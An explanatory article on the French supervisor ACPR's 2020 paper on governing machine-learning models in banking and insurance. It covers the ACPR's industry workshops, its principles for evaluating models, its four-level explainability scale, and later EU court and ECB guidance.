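# The ACPR's 2020 Paper on Governing Artificial Intelligence in Finance

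## What is the ACPR's 2020 paper, and what did its workshops with firms find?

The Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution (ACPR) is the French authority that supervises banks and insurers, and it operates with the Banque de France, the country's central bank. It also protects the customers of these firms, oversees the firms' defences against money laundering and terrorist financing, and has powers to deal with institutions that fail. In June 2020 it published *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, a non-binding discussion document by Laurent Dupont, Olivier Fliche and Su Yang of its Fintech-Innovation Hub. The paper covers how financial firms should evaluate and control models that learn from data. It proposes four principles for judging a model and a four-point scale for the depth of an explanation, and includes 23 consultation questions for readers.

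The 2020 paper followed an earlier report, Fliche and Yang's *Intelligence artificielle* (2018), which resulted from a task force of trade associations, banks, insurers, start-ups and public authorities that the ACPR set up in early 2018. The ACPR opened a first consultation on the report that December. In its English summary, *Artificial intelligence*, the ACPR noted that AI projects were often less advanced in the processes a supervisor would consider most sensitive.

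Dupont and colleagues later wrote that this first consultation had shown the industry to be "particularly eager for regulatory guidance", but the replies were less enthusiastic. According to the ACPR's *Intelligence artificielle* (2019), which analysed the 36 written responses, most respondents opposed new regulation. They were open to recommendations but vague about which points needed clarifying. Nobody offered the useful definition of "explainability" that the ACPR had asked for, so it made sense to look at real systems next.

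Despite its title, the 2020 paper covers only machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. It excludes robotics, game theory and automated planning. It includes methods ranging from ordinary regression to deep neural networks, as well as software that classifies and analyses text. The paper distinguishes the algorithm, which is the learning procedure, from the model, which the algorithm produces from data and which is then used to make predictions. A linear regression algorithm, for instance, takes in past cases and produces a list of weights, which is the core of the model. The distinction matters to a supervisor because the same algorithm produces a new model each time a firm retrains it on new data.

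### How the workshops worked

In its March 2019 call for volunteers, the ACPR (2019) named three topics: anti-money laundering and combating the financing of terrorism (AML-CFT), the models that firms use to calculate their capital requirements, and customer protection. For each topic, it wanted to study one firm closely and two or three more in less depth, mostly through interviews. It hoped to finish each close study within three months, and the last by the end of September 2019. The work took longer, and the workshops ran from March 2019 to May 2020, according to the ACPR's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2020). The paper describes five of them in detail.

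Each firm first presented its algorithm and the explanation and governance problems it raised. In the primary workshops, data scientists from both sides then reviewed the firm's source code and models together. The ACPR's teams consisted of hub staff, a data scientist from the Banque de France and specialists in the topic. The Revue de l'ACPR's *L'ACPR a débuté ses ateliers d'IA avec la Place* (2019) reported that Tracfin, the French financial intelligence unit, joined the first workshop.

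The ACPR promised that the exercise would have no supervisory consequences. In return, the firms agreed not to claim that it had approved their algorithms. The published accounts are anonymous and, according to Dupont and colleagues, "do not in any way constitute an evaluation" of the systems. These terms probably made firms more willing to show the ACPR their code, but they also mean that the ACPR did not vouch for the figures that follow.

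### Sorting alerts about payments

Any system that flags payments makes two kinds of error. A false positive is an alert on a harmless payment, and a false negative is a missing alert on a payment that deserved one. False positives take up staff time, but staff notice the mistake when they read the alert. False negatives go unnoticed because nobody looks at a payment that raised no alert.

The people who read the alerts are part of internal control, which financial firms usually divide into three levels. Operating staff carry out the first level, compliance and risk teams carry out the second, and internal audit carries out the third by periodically checking that the other two work.

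The primary AML-CFT workshop dealt with sanctions screening at a banking group. The group's screening software compares payment messages with lists of people and entities under embargo or an asset freeze, and raises an alert when it finds a possible match. First-level reviewers assess the alerts using a decision grid. They pass any they cannot resolve to second-level reviewers, who can release the payment, reject it, or refer a possible namesake to the authority in charge of asset freezes.

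The bank had built a neural network, named True Positive Acceleration, to identify the most sensitive alerts and send them straight to second-level reviewers. Its inputs include how alike two names sound, the components of an address and the meaning of free-text fields. The network never closes an alert, so if it fails to flag a genuine match, the alert still goes to a first-level reviewer, as before. The workshop participants were therefore not troubled by slight overfitting, meaning that the network did somewhat better on its training data than on new cases.

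First-level workload fell by about 10%, an average according to the French version of the paper, Banque de France (2020). Second-level workload rose marginally. The saving also created a dependence on the network. If it breaks down, first-level staff must be able to take back the full volume, in a field where the law demands results and not just effort. Explanations mattered less here than elsewhere, because a reviewer can compare a name with a sanctions list without knowing why the software flagged it.

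Once a model takes over part of a reviewer's work, the bank has fewer human verdicts against which to measure it. So the bank kept first-level staff labelling cases in parallel with the network. Their labels let the bank keep checking the network's performance, even if payment patterns shifted, and provided fresh training data. Elsewhere in the paper, Dupont and colleagues call the operational gain from the AML-CFT work "proven", which is a strong word for a project that was still experimental and not yet in production.

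In the secondary workshop, a second banking group used machine learning to find suspicious transactions that it might have to report to Tracfin. Its existing software scores every transaction with fixed business rules. Transactions that score above one threshold go to first-level reviewers in the branches, and those above a higher threshold go to second-level specialists. The bank trained its model on a roughly even mix of validated alerts that staff had raised by hand and alerts from the rule engine. The rule engine had given a score of zero to a significant share of the hand-raised alerts. Staff were evidently noticing things that the rules could not, which left room to improve detection.

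This model runs on all transactions alongside the rule engine, rather than re-sorting existing alerts. It also uses facts about the customer, such as the length of the relationship and the value of assets. A high score produces an alert only if the rule engine has raised none on the same customer in the previous three months. The new alerts go directly to second-level reviewers.

With the model in place, the share of alerts that led to a suspicious activity report doubled. Dupont and colleagues give neither the starting rate nor the number of alerts, so the size of the gain in reports is unknown. The measure also excludes false negatives, since it covers only alerts that the system raised.

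The bank had considered parallel labelling but rejected it. Its AI team argued that any sample with enough false negatives to be useful would be too large to read. If, say, one unflagged transaction in 10,000 deserved a report, reviewers would have to read half a million to find about fifty. The first bank could use parallel labelling because its staff were labelling alerts that the screening tool had already flagged. Lowering the alert threshold, or sending a fixed number of the most suspicious unflagged cases for review, would also have caught some false negatives, but probably with too much extra work. Second-level staff were already handling more alerts than before, and the bank had started another AI project to move some of the rule engine's alerts back to first-level reviewers.

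Explanations mattered more in this workshop, because a compliance officer has to decide whether a pattern of behaviour is suspicious. The bank used SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction among its input variables to show how much each contributed. The idea comes from game theory, as a way to divide a joint gain among players. In an invented example, the average suspicion score is 5. Knowing only the size of a customer's transfers raises it to 15, knowing only the age of the account raises it to 8, and knowing both raises it to 20. Transfer size adds 10 points if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 11. Account age adds 3 or 5, so its value is 4. The two values add up to 15, the difference between this customer's score and the average.

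The bank's data scientists worked with these values while building the model. Compliance staff quickly found plain tables of the values inadequate, because a correct breakdown of a score did not by itself help them decide a case. After workshops with these users, the bank built a graphical interface that presented the same values in a more usable form.

Prioritising alerts has since become the most frequent use of AI in AML-CFT, according to the ACPR's *Atelier « Lutte contre le blanchiment et le financement du terrorisme (LCB-FT) »* (2025), a set of slides from a forum for firms. The aim is to eliminate alerts that are unlikely to need closer examination. The sanctions-screening network of 2019 only moved alerts up the queue, whereas a model that removes them can create new false negatives.

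### Credit models in place of capital models

An internal model is a bank's or insurer's own risk model, which it uses to calculate the capital it must hold. The ACPR had wanted to know how, and on what conditions, firms could use AI in such models. The candidates proposed credit models instead, so the topic changed, and by May 2019 the Revue de l'ACPR was announcing a workshop on "risk modelling". The two subjects are related, since a bank can use credit scores to build the risk classes from which it derives its capital requirement, but the workshops' findings apply only indirectly to internal models.

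One workshop looked at a banking group's credit scoring models for business loans, used vehicles and household equipment. Dupont and colleagues describe the household-equipment model most fully. It has to support a decision within five minutes. Fixed rules, such as those on age and excessive debt, come first and outweigh the score, and staff can override the outcome in either direction. To calculate the score, the bank mostly chose gradient-boosted trees, a technique that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

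The bank measured the benefit with the Gini score, which shows how well a credit model separates borrowers who default from those who repay. The score equals twice the AUC, minus one. The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a Gini score of zero, and perfect ranking gives one for both.

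The new model gained only a few Gini points over the traditional one on household equipment. The largest gain among the group's models was 23 points, which means that the model correctly orders between eleven and twelve more pairs in every hundred. Gains of that size came where the old model had discriminated poorly. In the bank's experience, even a small gain generally means a significant fall in expected credit losses. Most of the redesigned models could reach the group's minimum Gini score for credit models, but not for certain categories of applicants, including younger ones.

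It is unclear how much of this came from the algorithm, because the bank was also adding new internal data, such as customers' past behaviour, and the account does not separate the effect of better data from that of boosted trees. The bank was adding the data partly to depend less on outside credit bureaus. The new model ran alongside the traditional one, which still made the live predictions, and the teams had too little experience with the new model to judge its stability or how often it would need updating.

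This bank, too, chose SHAP for explanations, after trying LIME, a rival method that fits a simple model around a single prediction. Users found SHAP closest to what they knew from logistic regression, the traditional technique, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. The bank was also considering counterfactual explanations, which state the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome. These are awkward with decision trees, because a tree may split applicants at an age of 23.5 years, and nobody can give a customer a good reason for that cutoff.

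The other credit workshop involved a consulting firm that sells banks a platform for modelling the probability of default. Its designers had decided early on against putting a pure machine-learning model into production. They use complex models to discover where a simple one goes wrong, then repair the simple one by hand. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Check the quality of the data and prepare them.
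2. Fit a reference model of the traditional type, in practice a logistic regression.
3. Train more advanced challenger models, typically random forests (large collections of decision trees whose results the algorithm combines) or neural networks. The platform compares several hundred and keeps the best.
4. Find out where the reference model fails. In the case studied, 20% of the population accounted for 80% of the prediction error.
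5. Display the reasons behind the challenger's predictions, using SHAP and LIME.
6. Turn the difference into rules. Software identifies the groups that the reference model misclassifies, and an expert, usually from risk management, extracts simple rules that close as much of the gap as possible.
7. Combine the logistic regression and the rules into the final, hybrid model.

An invented example shows why this can work. A basic logistic regression gives each input a fixed weight. If short employment is a bad sign only for borrowers who also have large debts, the regression spreads the penalty over everyone with a short employment history. A neural network can pick up the combination. An expert who sees it can then write a single rule for that group, which captures most of the same effect and which an auditor can read. To explain an individual score, the firm gives the SHAP values for the regression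 and the rules that applied to the borrower.

The typical gain in Gini score was about 5%, but the paper does not specify whether this means points or a proportion of the old score. It also lists higher returns at constant risk appetite, with "around 50%" in brackets, but does not make clear whether the figure describes the returns or the risk appetite. The firm could not reproduce the results of early runs of the procedure, but later solved this problem. The client bank can drop a rule or go back to the plain regression at any time, which limits its dependence on the supplier, though it still needs staff who understand the method.

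Dupont and colleagues write in an appendix that such a model "combines the best of both worlds", the performance of a complex algorithm and the clarity of a simple one. The clarity is evident from the design, but the claim about performance would need a comparison between the hybrid and the best challenger, which the paper doesn't include.

### Prefilled quotes for home insurance

The customer-protection workshop took place at an insurer that prepares home-insurance quotes for people who already hold another policy, such as car insurance. Its models predict five things, with each prediction feeding into the next: whether the customer lives in a house or a flat, whether they own or rent it, how many rooms it has, whether they want cover for valuables, and the year it was built. The inputs include neighbourhood statistics on housing and income, the building's ground area and outline, and the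 customer's postal and email addresses. The insurer was already using the results in email campaigns and on incoming and outgoing calls.

About 90% of predictions for the first three items were correct, allowing an error of one room. The account has no accuracy figure for the valuables option or the year of construction. If the customer fails to correct a wrong prediction, the quote can become an unintentional false declaration and lead to a dispute when the customer makes a claim. The insurer therefore added a pop-up window that tells customers to check the details and correct them. It did not regard explaining individual predictions to customers as a major issue, and preferred to ask them for explicit confirmation.

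In the paper's most telling example, the insurer had at first ticked the valuables option in every quote, and 60% of customers unticked it. European law requires insurance sellers to offer products consistent with the customer's needs, and pre-ticking an option that most customers reject does not fit that duty well. The insurer then used the model's prediction to decide whether to tick the box in advance. This may well suit more people, but a default still affects customers who do not notice it. Of the 40% who had left the box ticked, some presumably wanted the cover and others never noticed it, but the data do not distinguish the two groups.

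### How much weight the results can carry

The five workshops, all with volunteers, are a small and favourable sample. The ACPR had asked for systems already in operation or well advanced, so a bank that had abandoned its project had little reason to apply. The performance figures describe the firms' own systems, mostly without sample sizes or starting values, and outsiders cannot check them because the firms are anonymous. The systems were also at different stages. The insurer's models and the second bank's detection tool were in use, the sanctions-screening network was experimental, and the household-credit model was still being tested alongside its predecessor.

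The accounts of how firms designed their systems deserve more trust than the percentages. In the primary workshops, the ACPR's side had reviewed the code, and a bank has little to gain from falsely reporting that its compliance staff could not use the explanations. Two banks facing similar problems came to opposite conclusions about parallel labelling, and Dupont and colleagues judged that each choice probably suited its context.

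## How does the paper say an AI model should be evaluated?

Dupont and colleagues propose four principles for evaluating a model: appropriate data management, performance, stability and explainability. They compare the principles to the points of a compass and write that a firm usually cannot maximise all four at once. A more complex model may predict better but be harder to explain. Frequent retraining can keep a model accurate but make it harder for the firm to reproduce an earlier version's decisions. The paper sets no minimum score for any principle, so each firm has to find its own balance.

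The conflict between accuracy and simplicity depends only partly on the type of algorithm. A random forest with thousands of trees is usually much harder to understand than a neural network with a single layer of a dozen neurons, even though decision trees have a reputation for clarity. A bank therefore cannot resolve this conflict by picking a method from a list of "simple" ones.

The ACPR received 26 written replies to its consultation on the paper. Dupont (2020) found in *Gouvernance des algorithmes d'intelligence artificielle dans le secteur financier* that respondents broadly accepted the principles but disputed many details. One respondent pointed out that data management can also conflict with explainability. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, limits how long a firm may keep personal data, but a firm may be unable to explain an old decision after deleting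 the data behind it.

### Data management

The first principle covers all data processing before and after the model is trained. A firm has to control the sources of its training and test data and know whether they are complete. It may alter the data in pre-processing, for example by duplicating rare cases or dropping protected variables. It may also alter the model's output in post-processing, for example to stop predictions from depending on a sensitive variable. Each of these steps can change the model's accuracy and fairness, so Dupont and colleagues want firms to document them as thoroughly as the source code.

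Firms must also comply with the GDPR and the rules of their own sector. An insurer may use machine learning to choose which customers to approach about a policy, but it must select them by their need for cover, not their ability to pay. Need is hard to estimate, so the insurer collects more data, and some of the new variables will probably correlate with income. Similarly, the rules on insurance pricing forbid certain variables, and leaving one out is not enough if the model can infer it from the others.

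Dupont and colleagues found that firms had barely begun to detect and correct bias. Firms validated their models and checked legal compliance, but they analysed fairness no further than they had with older methods and tended to neglect the risk that a model would reinforce existing biases. The paper attributes this to firms having introduced AI mainly in less critical processes, where fairness matters less. That explanation is generous to the firms, since two of the five workshops dealt with credit, where fairness does matter.

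Respondents to the consultation reported some tests for bias, including comparisons of error rates between groups. But they could test only for variables they held, such as age or nationality, and not for the sensitive characteristics that the GDPR restricts. They usually corrected bias by excluding discriminatory data or resampling, and few had much experience of correcting the model itself.

They also disagreed about whether to correct bias. Several warned against doing so systematically, arguing that some socio-economic differences reflect reality and a firm has to take them into account. The question is difficult partly because measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 60 of 100 in another. A perfect model accepts exactly those 140 people. It satisfies "equality of opportunity", because everyone who would repay gets a loan, but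 fails "statistical parity", because the two groups have different acceptance rates. A firm has to decide which kind of equality it wants, because more careful measurement can't resolve the conflict.

One respondent asked the ACPR and the CNIL, the French data protection authority, to define the metrics, ideally together. The ACPR returned to the subject in July 2026 with a discussion paper on algorithmic fairness in finance. It accepted replies to the accompanying *Questionnaire de consultation* (2026) until 30 September.

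### Performance

Dupont and colleagues distinguish predictive metrics from business metrics. Predictive metrics measure how well the model's output matches what happened. Examples are the AUC and the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of true cases that the model catches. Business metrics measure what the firm gains, such as time saved or losses avoided.

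A business metric must be compatible with the firm's legal duties. Sales revenue, the paper's example, probably is not. A model that maximises revenue would learn to offer expensive cover to the people most likely to accept it, whether or not they need it. This would build into the software the conflict of interest that European insurance law is meant to prevent.

Several respondents objected that the paper's examples of predictive metrics suit only binary classification, where the answer is yes or no, and even then only when the two classes are of similar size. In an invented example, 100 of a million payments are suspicious, and a money-laundering detection model catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Its AUC could be very high, yet staff would receive about 10,000 false alerts along with the 90 real ones. Respondents suggested other measures for unbalanced data, for predicting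 amounts such as insurance claims, and for ranking alerts. Their criticism of the examples is fair, but it doesn't contradict the paper's broader claim that suitable metrics exist for virtually every use in finance.

A model can also score well on a technical metric and be useless to the business. One example from the consultation is a model that predicts which customers will leave an insurer. A customer's request for a copy of their claims record is an excellent predictor, because people need the document when they switch. But the customer has already started to leave by then, so a model that relies on the request will direct staff to the customers they are least likely to keep.

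### Stability

A model that works at launch may not keep working. Dupont and colleagues identify three causes and write that firms seldom accounted for any of them in live systems.

The first is drift, a change over time in a model's input data or performance. The remedy is monitoring, starting with the input data, since that is often where the change begins. One bank in the workshops monitored its applicants with the Population Stability Index (PSI), a standard measure in credit risk. The firm divides a population into bins, such as income bands, and compares the share in each bin today with the share when it built the model:

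PSI = sum over all bins of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

The following example is not from the paper. A lender's applicants used to be half employees and half self-employed, and are now 60% employees and 40% self-employed. The employees contribute 0.10 × ln(1.2), or 0.018, to the PSI, and the self-employed contribute −0.10 × ln(0.8), or 0.022, for a total of about 0.04. Oracle's software documentation page *Population stability index* defines a value below 0.1 as no significant shift and a value above 0.25 as a significant one. The split would have to reach about 66/34 for the PSI to pass 0.1, which Burakov and Sudjianto (2026), in *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, still describe as a credit team's warning line.

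These thresholds are conventions, and they don't adjust for sample size. With ten bins and two samples of 200 people from the same population, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09. A PSI calculated on input data also doesn't detect changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. In a recession, applicants may look the same as before but default more often.

The second cause of instability is poor generalisation, where the model performs worse on new data than in testing. Firms can reduce the problem during design by testing on data from other periods or populations. They still have to monitor the model afterwards, because live data almost always differ from test data.

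Retraining is the third cause. It can correct drift, but the new version may give a different answer on the same input. If a customer asks in June why the bank refused a loan in March, the bank needs the version it used in March to answer. Dupont and colleagues recommend retraining less often where possible and archiving every version the firm has used.

Respondents disagreed about how much instability retraining causes. Some saw little danger if the firm measures each change and tests the new version against the old one. Another said that a model has to change when what it models changes, and that the task is to separate real changes from noise. A supplier of machine-learning software had seen several banks retrain on a fixed schedule, using entirely new data and ignoring their own monitoring. Dupont suggests retraining when the data have drifted significantly or performance has fallen,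 which seems more sensible.

Respondents also pointed out that a prediction can change the outcome, a problem that monitoring can make worse. If a model predicts that a customer will leave and an adviser persuades them to stay with a discount, the prediction looks like an error. A firm that retrains the model on such cases will teach it to ignore the warning signs. The remedy is to record the discount along with the outcome.

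### The four explanation levels

Dupont and colleagues consider explainability the principle that most distinguishes AI from older business processes. Ideally, an explanation is accurate, complete, easy to understand, short, useful for action, robust when the data change, and adaptable to different readers. No explanation can have all these qualities, since a short account of a complicated model has to leave things out. The paper therefore ranks explanations by depth on a four-level scale.

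| Explanation level | Question it answers | How to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observation | How does the algorithm work, and what is it for? | Watch how outputs vary with inputs, or read an information sheet on the algorithm, model and data |
| 2. Justification | Why does the algorithm produce this result? | Simplify material from explanation levels 3 and 4, perhaps adding counterfactuals, or train the model to produce explanations itself |
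| 3. Approximation | How does the algorithm work? | Apply explanatory methods to the model, and analyse the structure of the algorithm, model and data |
| 4. Replication | How can one prove that the algorithm works correctly? | Review the code line by line, all the datasets, and the model with its parameters |

Explanation levels 1 and 3 address the same question but differ in how closely someone has examined the model. For a loan model, a level 1 explanation might state that a decision tree estimates the risk of default from income, debts and employment. At level 2, the bank would tell an applicant that the loan was refused because their debts were high relative to their income. A level 3 explanation might show how much each variable generally contributes to the score, and level 4 would require the full review. Almost all respondents wanted worked examples of this kind.

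The explanation level a firm needs depends on who will receive the explanation and how much risk the firm takes by letting AI replace human control. The paper applies these two factors to four uses.

| Use of AI | Recipient | Main risks | Explanation level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing an insurance payout | Customer | Dissatisfaction | 1 |
| | Internal control | Operational, compliance, financial | 2 |
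| | Auditor | Operational, compliance, financial | 3 |
| Prefilling an insurance quote | Customer | Misinformation, discriminatory bias | 2 |
| | Internal control or internal auditor | Misinformation, discriminatory bias | 3 |
| Calculating solvency margins | Validation team | Faulty solvency model, compliance | 4 |
| | Management and supervisory bodies | Faulty solvency model, compliance | 2 |
| Raising asset-freezing alerts | Second-level analyst | None, if working methods stay the same | 1 |
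| | Internal control | Missed or false alerts, compliance | 2 |
| | Auditor | Missed or false alerts, compliance | 3 |

In asset freezing, the analyst, internal control and the auditor need different explanations of the same model. The analyst needs the least explanation, since checking a name against a sanctions list doesn't require knowing the reasons for the model's result. Internal control needs those reasons because it has to know whether the system misses sanctioned people or overwhelms staff with false alerts. The auditor faces the same risks but has to judge the system itself, and so needs to know how the model works.

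The team validating a solvency model needs a level 4 explanation because an error could leave a bank or insurer with too little capital. The directors who approve the model are responsible for the same risk, but they need only a level 2 explanation because their job is different and doesn't require them to read code.

Some respondents wanted explanation level 3 for the asset-freezing analyst, to build trust in the model and direct attention to the variables that mattered. One wanted level 4, because of the risk of non-compliance or discrimination. The paper's choice seems defensible for matching names against a list, and the paper says this choice depends on the analyst's method staying the same. It would not suit the search for suspicious transactions, which the table does not cover, because compliance staff in the workshops needed reasons for that task.

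### Weaknesses of the scale

Many respondents had trouble separating explanation levels 2 and 3, which they considered the most important. The definitions make the two easy to confuse, because simplifying an approximation is one way to produce a justification. Some respondents suggested dropping level 2 or splitting it into simple and detailed forms. Others questioned the ranking because the four kinds of explanation seemed complementary.

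The paper is also inconsistent about what the scale measures. Dupont and colleagues write that a level describes an explanation, not a model. A decision tree can be explained at level 4, by setting out every branch, or at level 1, by giving only its type and inputs. In the chapter on audit, however, they write that an algorithm has a "maximum explainability level". This could mean the deepest explanation anyone can produce, but the same chapter also uses the scale for the depth a firm's risk policy requires. The achievable depth and the required depth should have separate names, because a firm may need a deep explanation of a model whose supplier won't release the code.

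Explanation level 4, replication, attracted the most doubt. In a technical appendix, Dupont and colleagues explain that replication means reproducing a model's behaviour exactly, without necessarily understanding how it works. A deep neural network may therefore qualify, although one suggestion in the consultation was to rule out deep learning at this level. Some firms had already written the same algorithm in two or three programming languages to check that the versions agreed. This is a good way to find programming errors, but if the training data are biased, every version will reproduce the bias. Respondents therefore had reason to call replication a test of correct implementation, or an audit trail, more than an explanation.

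Reviewing all of a model's code is also hard, because even a simple regression program relies on outside software libraries, and nobody can review the code of a closed library. Some respondents feared that supervisors would demand suppliers' code without helping the people the model affects.

A deeper explanation is not necessarily more reliable. Several respondents noted that some methods give very different explanations for two almost identical cases. Other methods rely on improbable data. For example, one that varies age and job history separately may test the model on a 22-year-old with 30 years of employment. Dupont and colleagues also warn that someone can build a discriminatory model for which LIME and SHAP produce reassuring explanations. They list robustness among the qualities of a good explanation but leave it out of the scale, so respondents were right to want firms to test the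 stability of explanations separately.

### What does a refused borrower need to know?

Counterfactual explanations are the paper's most practical proposal for customers. If a bank refuses a loan to a household with a monthly income of €2,000, the method searches for the most similar application that the model would have accepted, and might find that an income of €2,200 would have been enough. The method can favour changes in spending if the household could cut its spending more easily than raise its income. It can also show successful applicants how far they were from being refused.

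Dupont and colleagues write that these are the only explanations to involve causal relations. This is true only within the model, where changing the income changes the decision. It doesn't follow that a higher income would make this borrower more likely to repay.

Many respondents knew little about counterfactuals, and those who were familiar with them disagreed about giving them to customers. Some lenders keep the exact inputs to their scores secret so that applicants cannot falsify them, and a counterfactual would reveal some of those inputs. Other respondents doubted that customers would accept such explanations. One saw counterfactuals as a way to protect trade secrets, because the bank can explain one decision without disclosing the whole model.

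In *The ACPR's guidelines on explainability* (Télécom Paris, August 2020), Astrid Bertrand argued that the ACPR had underestimated what it owes to affected individuals. She cited a Dutch court ruling that people have a right to understand a model even when humans validate its recommendations. However, her summary of the scale gives consumers explanation level 1 and auditors level 4, while the ACPR's table gives customers level 1 for a payout and level 2 for a quote, and auditors level 3. Her objection is stronger for cases the table omits. It has no row for a refused loan, and none of its asset-freezing rows concerns the customer whose payment the bank blocks.

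The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since ruled on a similar refusal in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). An Austrian customer could not get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her credit as too poor. The court held that the GDPR gives people a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data and reached its result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, but a national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

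Explanation level 1 is therefore too little for such decisions, because a model's purpose and general inputs do not explain why it rejected an applicant. The code and parameters behind level 4 would not satisfy the CJEU either, because a customer could not understand them. A clear justification at level 2, possibly with a counterfactual, comes closest. Bertrand was thus right that a refused customer may be owed more than the lowest level, but the customer needs a more useful explanation rather than the most technical one.

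The judgment also weakens the secrecy argument. A firm that considers the information a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law cannot rule out access in advance. Lenders may still choose another form of explanation, since the judges offered the counterfactual approach as only one option.

The right to an explanation covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A credit score can fall under it even when a person is involved in the decision. Arthur Cox's briefing *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) discusses the earlier SCHUFA ruling, under which a credit agency's score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The household-equipment lender in the workshops let staff override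 its score, but if they rarely did, its refusals may still have needed an explanation.

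## How does the paper say firms and supervisors should control AI?

Dupont and colleagues want firms to plan their controls while designing a model, because some controls are hard to add later. For example, an auditor cannot retrace how a team built a model if the team kept no records.

Dupont and colleagues say a firm should first establish how much depends on the model. A network that routes sanctions alerts has a critical role because it works in real time and its mistakes could overload the compliance team. By contrast, they consider software that picks customers for a sales campaign hardly disruptive. In the consultation answers that Dupont analysed, one respondent disagreed, arguing that selling changes fundamentally once software uses a customer's voice or image to help give advice.

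The model's role also determines how strict the engineering has to be. A marketing team can reasonably build a model by trial and error for a single campaign. For systems like those in the workshops, Dupont and colleagues recommend software industry practices such as automated builds, reproducible versions and quality checks. In every case, the firm should be able to trace how it made the model. Some respondents pointed out that machine learning is harder to control than ordinary software. A new input variable can affect every later step and change performance unpredictably, and a model can be harmful even if its code has no bugs.

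Before launch, technical staff, business experts and risk committees should all examine the model. In the credit-scoring workshop, the team that built a model sent the bank's validation team the documentation and the entire source code. The validators reran the code that trained and tested the model to see whether they got the same results. They could do this review only because they had the skills to evaluate the model on all four of the paper's principles. Where the model was also used in capital calculations, the group's risk committee had to approve the strategy, such as whether to hold risk constant or reduce it.

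The sanctions-screening bank planned a formal validation once a year and after each significant change, but argued that machine learning also needs statistical checks in between, ideally continuous ones. Continuous checks would make the distinction between initial validation and later review less important. Dupont and colleagues thought it sensible not to burden the bank's experimental project with a heavy process. One respondent called lighter initial validation unrealistic, because risk departments require independent reviews that don't fit into a short cycle.

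After launch, the firm must monitor the model. For a model that raises alerts, this means tracking how many reach second-level reviewers and how many turn out to be false. Staff need dashboards for this and enough expertise to diagnose problems. Dupont and colleagues want the people who monitor a model to be separate from its users but in close contact with its designers. One respondent described automatic drift alerts as a safety net, because they often go off too late to avoid a period of poorer performance.

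The firm also needs a fallback in case its model fails. Suppose an insurer's model filters damage claims, approving some for payment and sending the rest to staff. The insurer loses money if the model approves too many, while approving too few leaves staff behind and leads more customers to dispute their claims. If the insurer has kept its old process, it can return to it during repairs, but if it has rebuilt its work around the model, it needs a purpose-built fallback, which must also pass validation. Respondents suggested switching to a simpler model or to a slower human team, but a human team can take over only if it still knows how to do the work.

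### Human review

Dupont and colleagues want the staff who use a model to stay independent of it, because experts can spot obvious errors. They also see two ways human review can fail.

The first is that staff may defer to the model and approve results they doubt, because an employee who contradicts it and turns out to be wrong may get the blame, while one who follows a wrong prediction can blame the model. According to one respondent, most banks' frameworks for managing model risk neglect this effect on behaviour.

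A second risk is that staff who write or edit the explanation of a model's result may give reasons that had nothing to do with it, which can hide the model's faults. Dupont and colleagues therefore recommend that humans not define or formulate the model's explanations. This rule makes sense for the record of what the model did, but it can't cover the whole decision. When a loan officer overrides a model's refusal, the reasons are the officer's own, and the bank should record them separately.

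One respondent questioned whether human independence helps, arguing that advisers in remote customer service judge a customer's risk no better than the model does. The respondent said an analysis had found that advisers' overrides led to riskier decisions. Dupont's account includes no figures. If most of the overrides turned refusals into approvals, the resulting loans would be riskier than average even if the advisers had chosen well. A fairer test would compare these loans with ones the model had only just approved.

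Respondents also disagreed about having staff process cases in parallel with a model. Several favoured it because it tests the model continuously and keeps staff familiar with cases they would otherwise stop seeing. Another considered it too expensive except while the model is being built, and sometimes impossible because the old tool no longer exists. The cost depends heavily on how rare the errors are, which is why one bank in the AML-CFT workshops had rejected the idea.

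### Changes to internal models

A bank must report material changes in its internal models to its supervisor because they may change the amount of capital it must hold. The bank's policy lists the events that trigger a report, such as an adjustment that exceeds a set threshold. Experts usually decide on these adjustments in a traditional model, but a machine-learning model changes when it learns from new data, so it is less obvious what should trigger a report.

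Dupont and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the existing policy can cover both. Traditional models also take their parameters from data. Banks already have to compare predictions with outcomes and update the parameters accordingly, and some market-risk models update their volatility estimates on a fixed schedule. The duty to report a change depends on whether it is material, whatever the technique. Respondents agreed, but wanted banks to run the old and new versions of a model side by side before switching.

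The argument is convincing for occasional, deliberate retraining but weaker for models that update themselves, because small changes can add up. Suppose a bank treats a 5% change in estimated losses as material, and its model raises the estimate by 1% in each of six monthly updates. No single update reaches the threshold, but together they raise the estimate by just over 6%. Some respondents thought banks might have to avoid self-updating models where models must be validated before use.

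The European Central Bank, which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, has since addressed this problem in its guide to internal models, ECB (2025). Under the guide, banks with self-updating models should detect when minor automatic changes add up to a material one, and should prevent material changes from taking effect automatically. The ECB also generally expects a bank to classify the initial switch from a largely traditional model to a mostly machine-learning one as a material change.

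Respondents to the ACPR's consultation disagreed about whether internal models should use machine learning. Some would let it make the predictions if the bank defined its scope, justified the choice of algorithm, and showed that the model predicted better and was easier to interpret. Others would use it only to discover rules or new variables for a simpler model, as the consulting firm in the workshops did.

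The ECB allows both, and its expectations depend on the model's complexity and on where in the model the bank uses machine learning. It does not count linear or logistic regression as machine learning, so a regression with a few added rules would probably face lighter demands than a neural network that makes the predictions itself.

A bank that does use machine learning should:

- show that the gain in performance justifies the added complexity;
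- measure how much each input contributes to the model's predictions overall, and how much the main inputs contribute to each one;
- check at least once a year that its explanation tools are suitable;
- document the model well enough for someone to replicate it, including the random seeds used in training.

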